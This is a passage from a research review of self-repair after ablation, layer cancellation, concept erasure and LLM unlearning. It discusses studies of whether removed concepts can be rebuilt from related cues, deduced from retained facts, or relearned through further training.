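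Some late layers also normally lower the score of the model's top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where both changes were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers also replace the features that the ablated layer would have supplied, which is the important question for anyone trying to remove a concept. The score for "baseball" could recover even if no later layer rebuilds what the ablated one represented about Wagner.

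### Several causes at once

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating individual attention heads in several families of models. They found it in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Ablating a head that supported the right word sometimes raised that word's score.

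Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a useful head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right word has a score of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and the ablation scales up the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

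Later layers can also restore a suppressed effect because some neurons partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, the net effect is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. In one Llama model, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of a particular head's effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the top ten repairers in more than 16% of cases, so it would be hard to find a fixed set of neurons to ablate along with the head.

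*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified a head in GPT-2 small that cancels in this way. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because it has already appeared. The head detects this prediction and lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the task with Mary and John, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were ablated.

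McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Ablating the name movers therefore weakened the suppression of the right name and caused more heads to copy it.

### The dose law

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. An ordinary ablation compares only the states before and after, which isn't enough to distinguish a component that switches on when another fails from one that always responds in proportion to the other's signal. The researchers therefore changed the signal gradually.

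The researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers measured the margin by which the model's score for the right answer exceeded its score for the wrong one. One neuron in Llama, and two in each of the other models, accounted for more than half of the effect. When the researchers gave these "core" neurons the activity they had on the partner statement, the total margin for the two statements fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%.

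They describe any such change as a dose:

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value the researcher gives the neuron, m is its average activity on the two statements, and Δ is its activity on the partner statement minus its activity on the current one. Suppose a neuron has activity 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 is a dose of +1, and setting it to 1 is a dose of −1. Setting it to 3 is a dose of 0, and the neuron then carries no information about which statement the model has read.

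Zero ablation gives this neuron a dose of −1.5, which signals "false" more strongly than the false statement does. Mean ablation can also miss the neutral point. If the neuron's average over all statements is 3, this pair gets a dose of 0, but a pair with activities of 4.5 and 3.5 gets a dose of −2. Standard ablations therefore give different inputs different doses that the researcher doesn't choose.

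At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contributions of units in later layers. They gave a unit the activity it would have on the partner statement, with the core changed by the matching dose there, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution means that the unit supports the right answer. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that approximately

contribution = constant + slope × dose

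The constant is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. Units with a negative slope are called counterweights because they oppose the core, and those with a positive slope are called relays because they pass on its signal.

The following example uses made-up numbers. The core contributes 2 × dose to the margin, one counterweight contributes −0.2 − 0.5 × dose, and the rest of the model contributes 1.5.

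| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Rest of the model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (no change) | 2 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | −2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

Moving the dose from +1 to 0 removes the core's contribution of 2, but the margin falls by only 1.5 because the counterweight now opposes the right answer less. This 0.5 difference isn't a repair, although it resembles one, because the counterweight follows the same rule at every dose. At 0 it still slightly favours the wrong answer. At −1 it favours the right answer only because it opposes the core, which now points to the wrong one, and it carries no information of its own about whether the statement is true.

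Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found that 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The paper also shows one strong example from each of the four models, with slopes from −0.03 in Llama to −1.16 in Qwen. All four examples have negative constants, so none was a spare source of the right answer.

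The law also predicted measurements that the researchers had left out when fitting it. At doses of +0.5 and −0.5, it explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This required separate constants for true and false statements. With one constant for both, the predictions for Mistral were less accurate than each unit's average.

Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output direction also tended to have larger slopes, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports the view that the opposition exists before ablation, and that ablation only releases it.

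The straight line is only an approximation. A slightly curved line had about a sixth of its squared error at the half doses, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The results are therefore good evidence that the response is smooth rather than a sudden switch, but weaker evidence that it is exactly proportional to the dose. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't show how common counterweights are in general.

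Ahmad and colleagues then returned to GPT-2 small and the task with two names. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues had studied had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. Five of the others were backup heads, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is also released opposition.

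This conclusion seems too strong for the backup heads. A spare copying head would also have a negative slope if the name movers suppressed it in proportion to their own activity. A researcher would have to check the constant to distinguish such a head from a pure counterweight. A positive constant would mean the head still supplies the right name when the name movers carry no information about that name.

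### Layers that partly cancel the one before

Cancellation also happens in models that nobody has ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layers' outputs across about 100,000 tokens and reported that adjacent layers often write in partly opposite directions. In five of seven model families, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers' outputs was typically between −0.15 and −0.3, and it sometimes reached −0.4. Two unrelated directions in spaces with this many dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0.

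The cancellation appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Models seem to learn it during training, since one OLMo model showed no consistent cancellation 5% of the way through training but had begun to show it by 21%.

To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up and down before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition rose almost linearly with the size of that output. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes pushed in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network. If the next layer had only stopped opposing the output, its push would have fallen to zero, so in these cases it may have been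 supplying some of what was missing. The researchers caution that such extreme edits put the model in states that don't occur in normal use.

For the directions that made up most of a layer's output, the next layer's responses clustered around two values. It responded to some directions with about −1 for each unit, which cancels them, and to others with about +0.5, which strengthens them. Suppose a bird feature has strength 1 at layer 10. If layer 11 responds with −1, the total after layer 11 is 0 whether or not the feature is suppressed at layer 10. If layer 11 responds with +0.5, the total is 1.5, and suppressing the feature at layer 10 reduces it to 0.

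An SAE trained on one layer can't distinguish these cases. If a researcher suppresses a feature that is reliably active on birds and sees no effect, they might conclude that the model has another copy, but the next layer may have been about to cancel the feature anyway. Checking the same direction one layer later, with and without the suppression, would help show which explanation is right. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that this cancellation could be why steering a model often requires pushing features far beyond their normal range.

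The paper proposes that each layer produces several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. When a model processes the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". The paper doesn't test this directly, but the proposal fits its finding that cancellation is most common on tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers and punctuation.

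### Erasing at one layer or at every layer

If later layers can restore a concept, it matters where a researcher erases it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that erases a property from a model's activations and measures how much worse the model then does its normal task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this method assumes a probe can read the property and the erasure removes it precisely.

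Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to erase grammatical properties from BERT just before it predicts words, so no later layers could restore them. The table shows how often BERT gave the right word after the erasure when that word was visible in its input. Before the erasure, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property erased | Directions removed, out of 768 | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
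|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing the 12 parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech again and retrained the output step, accuracy rose to 97.3%. This suggests losing the parts of speech was enough to explain the damage, although the erasure may have removed other information too.

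Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, even though a probe could detect these starts with 85% accuracy before the erasure, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using this information. An edit near the beginning of the network can reveal such earlier use, which an edit at the end can't, but it leaves many later layers that might restore the property.

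Concept scrubbing, a method from *LEACE*, avoids this choice by erasing the concept from the input to every layer. The researcher has to fit the erasers in order, from the first layer on, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Suppose that for texts about birds, layer 1 normally adds 1 to a coordinate and layer 2 subtracts 1. After layer 2, the coordinate is the same for all texts, so an eraser fitted to the unedited model leaves it unchanged. If scrubbing removes layer 1's contribution but layer 2 still subtracts 1 because of other cues, the coordinate is now 1 lower for texts about birds than for other texts. An eraser fitted after the earlier edits would remove this difference.

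The experiment that erased parts of speech from LLaMA used scrubbing. The model's error rose sharply, which shows that the model couldn't make up for the loss. But scrubbing removes only information that linear probes can detect. A layer could still recover the concept from information encoded nonlinearly and use it before the next erasure, and no erasure follows the last layer.

### Three kinds of recovery

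Researchers use "recovery" and "self-repair" for at least three different things. Suppose someone suppresses a bird feature at layer 10 and the model's score for "bird" hardly falls.

- **Redundant copies:** another feature already represented birds, and later layers use that one.
- **Released opposition:** a later neuron used to lower the score for "bird" in proportion to the suppressed feature, and now it lowers it less.
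- **Fresh inference:** later layers work out that the text is about a bird from other information, such as feathers and a nest.

Simple probes at several layers could help separate these explanations. If a copy exists, a new probe should still detect birds immediately after the suppression. If released opposition is the only cause, the probe should fail there and at every later layer. If later layers infer the concept afresh, the probe should fail at first and succeed later. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could itself infer the bird from the feathers and the nest.

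The evidence for released opposition is the strongest. The dose experiments show it in four models, and Rushing and Nanda's cancelling neurons and the suppressing heads in GPT-2 small fit the same description. But it can't be the whole explanation, because all four models still favoured the right answer on average even when the core neurons carried the opposite signal. Other parts of those models must have carried information about whether the statement was true.

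Redundancy probably explains much of the rest. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, so the behaviour disappears only when both are removed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Removing all the blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the losses from removing each block alone. Random disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so when one block was removed, the others seem to have supplied its content. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are redundant in a similar sense, because "Mary" was still present in the activations for the earlier part of the sentence and they copied it from there.

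These experiments provide little evidence of fresh inference, mainly because few of them could have detected it. Most removed components that push the output towards an answer, rather than removing a concept while leaving other cues to it in place. Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis that would make fresh inference likely, in which each layer receives a draft of the answer and revises it to make it more accurate. They support it with the finding that backup heads start copying names when given the activations that name movers normally read. But some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, don't seem to have any backup, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

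*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) comes closer to testing inference, because it studies how models recover from corrupted input. One experiment makes some attention heads spread their attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so they can no longer pick out the most informative parts of the context. If recovery depends on selecting those parts, it should weaken.

Later layers restore a suppressed concept only when they infer it again from other cues. If a redundant copy keeps the behaviour going, the concept never left the model, and the researcher needs to find and suppress that copy. If the output score recovers because components that were lowering it now lower it less, the output has recovered without the concept, and suppressing more of the concept's features may be unnecessary. But if later layers can infer "bird" from feathers and a nest, suppressing every bird feature at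 layer 10 won't be enough. The researcher must either keep erasing the concept in later layers or remove those cues as well.

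## Can a concept be rebuilt from other cues?

The theory account predicts that people can recover a concept from related facts after losing its typical features. A network that has lost its bird features might likewise infer that an animal is a bird if told that it hatched from an egg in a nest and that its parents are sparrows. To test this, a researcher must remove a concept's features, leave the related knowledge in place, and then ask the network about the concept indirectly.

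### Objects that return under descriptions

This test is fairly easy to run on image generators, because a prompt can describe a thing without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five methods for removing concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers in this field call such methods concept erasure, but the methods change the generator's weights, so they are closer to unlearning than to LEACE, which edits activations.

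The tests covered 206 concepts in five domains: everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and brand logos. ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions of each concept without naming the concept. The generators made 30 pictures for each prompt, and a classifier checked each picture for the concept. The table shows how often the object appeared, averaged over 79 kinds of object.

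| Generator | Object named | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.4, unedited | 94.3% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Version 1.4 after CA | 83.5% | 74.3% | 78.8% |
| Version 1.4 after ESD | 10.3% | 32.4% | 38.3% |
| Version 1.4 after UCE | 17.4% | 22.0% | 26.2% |
| Version 1.4 after MACE | 1.4% | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Version 2.1, unedited | 92.7% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| Version 2.1 after FMN | 94.2% | 74.1% | 78.8% |

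CA and FMN hardly removed the objects even when the prompt named them, so their results can't show whether a removed concept can be rebuilt. MACE almost completely stopped the generator from drawing named objects, but the generator still drew the object in 29.5% of pictures when given a long description, more than a third of the unedited generator's rate.

ESD, UCE and MACE alter the weights through which the prompt guides the picture, so that a word such as "dog" leads to something unrelated while other words keep their usual effects. One description of a dog mentions a loyal companion, a wagging tail and eagerness for a walk, but almost nothing about what a dog looks like. A generator that had lost the appearance of dogs could hardly reconstruct it from these details. More likely, the edit broke the link from the word to the concept, and the description reached the concept by another route.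 Atomism and the theory account predict this result equally well.

Results for art styles are harder to interpret. MACE cut how often a style appeared from 67.8% to 3.6% when the prompt named it, but only from 18.6% to 11.6% when the prompt briefly described it. At rates this low, some of the remaining cases could be the classifier's mistakes. ESD, UCE and MACE were also less effective at removing logos when the prompt described them instead of naming them. When the prompt named the concept, all three were least successful at removing unsafe content. The celebrity results can't be used to test the theory account, because the unedited generator drew the right person from a short description only 4% of the time.

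Petsiuk and Saenko's earlier paper, *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024), studied another indirect route besides descriptions, in which combinations of other concepts can bring back an inhibited one.

### Erasing a combination but keeping its parts

Sometimes the concept to remove is a combination of other concepts. A company might want its image generator to draw cats and to imitate Van Gogh, but never to draw a cat in Van Gogh's style. Suppressing the "cat" feature would remove every cat, and suppressing the "Van Gogh" feature would remove everything else in his style, such as sunflowers. In Medin and Schaffer's task with white and black objects, too, only the combination matters.

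Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concepts Erasing*, trained generators to make this distinction. Their method keeps a running average of the generator's internal activity for cats in permitted styles. Training pulls the activity for these cats towards the average and pushes the activity for cats in forbidden styles away from it. The table shows the results of removing six styles for one object, one after another.

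| Method | Object unrecognisable in forbidden styles | Object recognisable in permitted styles | Other objects recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100% | 12% | 24% |
| UCE | 100% | 22% | 19% |
| Xiao and colleagues' method | 91% | 84% | 83% |

The older methods removed the forbidden pictures by damaging nearly everything else. The new one seems to teach the generator only to avoid certain combinations, such as the cat in a particular style. Permanent removal is especially hard here because the generator has to keep both the cat and the style, and if it is good at combining concepts, it has everything it needs to put them back together. Xiao and colleagues say their evaluation doesn't establish whether anyone can recover the erased combinations. *EMMA*'s results are a good reason to repeat that evaluation with prompts that describe the combinations instead of naming them.

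### Deducing a fact from a family tree

Research on language models has mostly studied single facts, where one can list exactly what would let someone deduce the missing one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses invented families. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father, anyone who extracts both can deduce the forgotten fact. Unlearning is "deep" only if nobody can deduce the target fact from those that remain.

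The following extended version of the example has five related facts:

1. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Xavier's wife is Camila.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
5. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

Assume that a husband's child is also his wife's child, and that each relationship implies its reverse.

| Facts removed along with the target | Can someone still deduce the target? |
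|---|---|
| None | Yes, from fact 1 |
| 1 | Yes, from facts 2 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | Yes, from facts 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No |
| 1, 4 and 5 | No |

Blocking the deduction requires removing three facts besides the target. The developer has to remove either the marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father. If Wyatt has a sister and the model contains the fact that Camila is her mother, the target can also be deduced through the sister, so the developer has to remove at least one of the facts used in that deduction too.

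Wu and colleagues trained four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to unlearn 55 facts, one at a time, using four methods. Because a set of 48 rules allowed some relationships to be deduced from others, deeply unlearning a fact meant removing enough facts to block every deduction of it, which could require removing more than ten. For more than half of the facts in the dataset, a search found 6 to 17 different sets that would block every deduction without including any unnecessary facts.

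Removing the target alone was easy, but no method could remove at least 80% of a minimal set, on average, while keeping at least 80% of everything else. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on the target, came closest. In Llama 2, it removed 75% of a minimal set while still keeping at least 80% of the rest.

Even removing 80% of a minimal set is a lenient standard, because the target can still be deduced if one fact in the set remains, unless the method also removed something else that blocks the deduction. Most of the damage was also to facts close to the target. When gradient ascent removed at least 80% of a minimal set from the two larger models, they kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family facts.

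### Clues that fall short of proof

Real families include stepchildren, so facts 2 and 4 would only make it likely that Wyatt is Camila's child. Most real knowledge supports this kind of probable inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, but a volcano is clearly the better guess.

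To measure such inferences, they took 200 facts that each of two models had learned, from a database built largely from Wikipedia, and tried to remove them with five unlearning methods. For each target fact, they tested the unlearned model on related facts up to three steps away. They gave the related facts it retained to a second language model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly those facts supported the target. Counting related facts lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them.

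The problem is less uniform than these percentages suggest. In many settings, the method had barely removed the target, scoring below 0.2 out of 1, so even a small absolute change was a large percentage. Where unlearning had worked well, related facts often made less difference. For example, one method's score on Qwen2.5 fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, though that method also changed about 40% of the model's answers to neighbouring questions.

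The judge can also be lenient. In one case it inferred that an architecture firm had created a building because the firm is known for its link with the property company that owns it. That is a reasonable guess, but the company could have hired someone else.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in chains of facts, where removing one intermediate fact often fails to remove the whole sequence. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Wei, Niu and colleagues, however, the deduction happens outside the unlearned model. Wu and colleagues apply logical rules to the remaining facts, and Wei, Niu and colleagues give those facts to a judge. The results show that the models keep enough information for someone else to work out the answer, which may be all an attacker needs, but they don't show a network rebuilding anything itself.

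### A city identified by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, show that a model can do this kind of inference itself. They gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these and other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance places the hidden city on a circle. A second narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually determines it. No single training example contained enough information to identify a city, so the model had to combine many of them.

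Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average when asked directly. They also gave the right local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. A model that tended to answer "Paris" to any question would sometimes be right by luck, so the researchers measured how often the models gave the same answer to questions about the *other* hidden cities. The real results were clearly better than this baseline.

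GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning, so the inference seems to have happened during training. This is more worrying for developers who censor training data than for those who suppress features while running a finished model, because a finished model gets no further training in which to combine the clues.

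GPT-3.5 also already had a rich concept of Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to it, not build the concept from nothing. If someone had truly removed the concept of Paris from the model, it might still have worked out the right coordinates from the distances, but not the food. The result is most relevant to removals that only disconnect a concept from its name, as MACE may have done with dogs.

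### Explaining the concept again

Someone can also supply the missing concept in the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three toy definitions: a cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a big, striped cat; and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model still has "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. A user can then give the model a working concept of a tiger by describing a big, striped cat, whatever name they use for it.

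The argument applies even to a model that never encountered tigers in training, which is the best result any unlearning method could achieve. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't enforce a content policy by itself, and that developers will also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They argue for this without reporting an experiment.

How much the user gets back depends on the concept. The toy tiger is a definition, so a single sentence restores all of it. Real tigers are also good swimmers, mostly hunt alone and have stripes on their skin as well as their fur. A user may have to supply these facts for the model to reason with them, and a user who can do that already has much of the knowledge the developer was trying to withhold. The user doesn't need to supply facts that the model can infer from other information it retains. Shumailov and colleagues point out that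 it is hard to predict which harmless facts will combine to allow such inferences.

### Filling in damaged text

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* looks at whether a model can fill gaps within a single run. The researchers trained small transformers on number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then corrupted some of the numbers and asked for the next one. A ten-layer model trained only on uncorrupted sequences still got about half of the answers right when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, it could tolerate 90% corruption. Five ordinary language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also answered some questions correctly after the researchers deleted, replaced or misspelled words.

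To see where the recovery happens, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* puts the original activations back at different positions in the text and measures the effect on the answer. In the early layers, restoring the corrupted positions has by far the largest effect. In later layers, the effect shifts to the undamaged positions, and finally to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

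When the ten-layer model succeeded, its activation at that last position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the activation from the clean sequence. When it failed, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the final layer. A model can apparently reach nearly the same internal state without part of its evidence if the rest of the context implies what is missing. A probe in a late layer could therefore give much the same result for an inferred concept as for the original.

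However, the experiments corrupted only the input, so the model kept all its features and everything it had learned about sequences. A model that reads "The sp_rrow built a nest" can use its concept of a bird to fill the gap, but a model whose bird features are suppressed has lost what it would use to do this. The experiments make it more plausible that later layers can infer a suppressed concept again, but they don't show this directly.

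### The cost of removing every cue

An obvious response is to remove the cues as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much more must be removed, using facts about the characters in Harry Potter. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still hold the facts that both are children of Arthur and Molly. The researchers search for such supporting facts and choose a "minimum cut", the set with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every route they found to the target fact. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident in it.

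Suppose the model's confidence in the four supporting facts is as follows.

| | Ron | Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly is the mother | 0.8 | 0.7 |

One route goes through Arthur and the other through Molly. Removing the two facts about Ginny's parents breaks both routes with the smallest total penalty, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, compared with 3.0 for removing all four facts. The model keeps the facts about Ron's parents but loses those about Ginny's.

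The researchers picked the 100 facts with the most supporting routes in each of two recent models, so these are hard cases. The table gives results for a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep. The forgetting score measures how thoroughly the unlearning broke the supporting routes, and the last column gives the share of answers to neighbouring questions that stayed the same.

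| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |

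Removing everything that supports a concept also damages neighbouring concepts, because they depend on the same knowledge, but if a developer keeps that knowledge, someone can use it to infer the concept. The minimum cut is a good compromise in Qwen but a much weaker one in Gemma. The method also removes more knowledge than the last column shows, because the neighbouring questions don't cover the supporting facts, including those it removes on purpose.

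A near-perfect forgetting score can also mean that the model has lost almost everything else along with the target. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove every supporting fact from Gemma, it forgot about Ron and Ginny, with a forgetting score of 1.000, but its scores for neighbouring answers and general reasoning both fell to zero.

The minimum cut also has the same weakness as a list of features, since it can break only the routes that someone has found. In Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a search of a reference database built from the books found 2,794. In Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, perhaps partly because the search missed more of the routes to the additional targets.

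*EMMA* found similar damage in pictures. After MACE had erased an object, the generator still drew randomly chosen other objects 91.6% of the time, but drew objects similar to the erased one only 79.4% of the time. The unedited generator drew both about 94% of the time. Erasing bicycles, for example, made the generator worse at drawing motorbikes. Better methods can reduce this tradeoff between erasing a concept and preserving related ones. UCE preserved similar objects better than MACE did (86.0%), and fewer erased objects reappeared under long descriptions. But no method can avoid the tradeoff entirely when two concepts share a feature that one of them needs, such as the stripes of tigers and zebras, or when they are as strongly correlated as lipstick and sex were in the photographs of faces.

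### What rebuilding takes

Removal can still be worthwhile, because rebuilding a concept takes both ability and the right cues. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 inferred hidden information better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and GPT-3.5 often failed to work out more complicated mathematical functions. The cues can also be inadequate for any model. For example, Stable Diffusion failed to draw celebrities from descriptions, because a few sentences about someone's career don't determine a face. Similarly, the cues available to blind people don't determine the colours of animals.

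If users can recover a removed concept only by finding a precise description, or by collecting a dozen facts and combining them correctly, many casual attempts will fail. The removal protects best against people who don't already know what they are looking for.

Even if an unlearned model is too weak to infer the answer, someone who wants it can extract the remaining facts from the model and do the reasoning elsewhere, as the judge did for Wei, Niu and colleagues. Treutlein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models were unlikely to piece together scattered information in situations that mattered for safety. Models have improved a lot since then, so a developer shouldn't rely on that judgement now. A removal that is good enough when a model is released may become inadequate later, even if the model doesn't change, because better reasoners can use the facts left in it.

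### Rebuilt, or never removed?

When a concept reappears after its component features are suppressed, the model may have rebuilt it from other cues, or the suppression may not have fully removed it. Removing the concept more thoroughly helps only in the second case.

To tell these apart, a researcher can give the same cues to the edited model and to the baseline from the recovery test, a similar model that never learned the concept. Suppose an unedited generator draws dogs from long descriptions 77% of the time and an edited one does so 30% of the time, which is close to MACE's average for objects. For the baseline, the researcher trains a third generator on the same pictures with every dog left out.

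| Rate at which the third generator draws dogs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 30% | The edited generator rebuilds dogs from the description and its other knowledge |
| About 5% | Much of the concept survived the edit |
| About 60% | The edit also damaged other knowledge that helps in drawing a dog |

Neither *EMMA* nor the studies of deduction include this comparison, so their results don't show how much of the recovery is rebuilding. Training a large generator from scratch without dogs would take a great deal of compute, but the experiment would take much less with invented facts. Using Wu and colleagues' families, a researcher could train one copy of a model on every fact and then make it unlearn that Wyatt is Camila's child, and train a second copy on every fact except that one. If both copies then name Camila's child equally often, the related facts are enough to explain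 the answer. If the unlearned copy does better, unlearning probably didn't remove the fact completely.

A quicker check, which doesn't need a second model, is to look for details that the cues and the model's other knowledge don't imply, since a rebuilt concept can't contain them. Suppose someone describes a big striped cat to a model that has supposedly forgotten tigers. If the model replies that the animal must have a tail, it could have inferred that from "cat". If it adds that the animal swims well and has striped skin under its fur, it almost certainly still has the concept of a tiger.

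## Does a removed concept stay removed under further training?

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which suggests that they had kept part of it. Researchers apply the same reasoning to neural networks by removing a concept, training the network on it again, and counting the steps until it returns. If a model first took 10,000 steps to learn French and needs only 300 to relearn it after removal, some of its French probably remained.

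However, the model may relearn French quickly because it was trained on Italian, so the recovery test needs a control that was never trained on French. If a control trained on Italian but not French needs 320 steps, almost all of the speedup comes from related knowledge, and leftover French accounts for at most 20 steps of it.

In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) compared speech recognition models relearning a language with models learning it for the first time. The training imitated the experience of children adopted from abroad, who often lose their first language completely but can relearn its sounds unusually quickly. The researchers trained each model on German, French or English, then switched it abruptly to another of the three. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 training updates, about the same as with shuffled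 input (25.4%). Yet models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than other models learned it for the first time.

The advantage also held against models whose first language was only related to the lost one, so general knowledge of similar languages doesn't fully explain it. The traces were mainly in the first four of 12 layers, which process sound before the model identifies phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model without this history removed much or all of the advantage. The models seem to have kept very little besides low-level information about sounds.

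Slow relearning can also be misleading. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learn sequences built from several levels of rules, then lose some of those rules through further training. The networks took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules than a network with random weights took to learn them, because training first had to undo the suppression. A developer who looked only at speed would wrongly conclude that these rules were gone. The networks relearned most higher-level rules faster than the random network learned them. This comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from traces of the deleted rules and how much from the rules the networks retained, since the random network started with neither.

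### Neurons that take over

In an early study of relearning, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined where a removed concept reappears in a network. They trained small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked neurons by how differently the neurons responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score for all names fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two further passes through the training data, it rose to 0.915.

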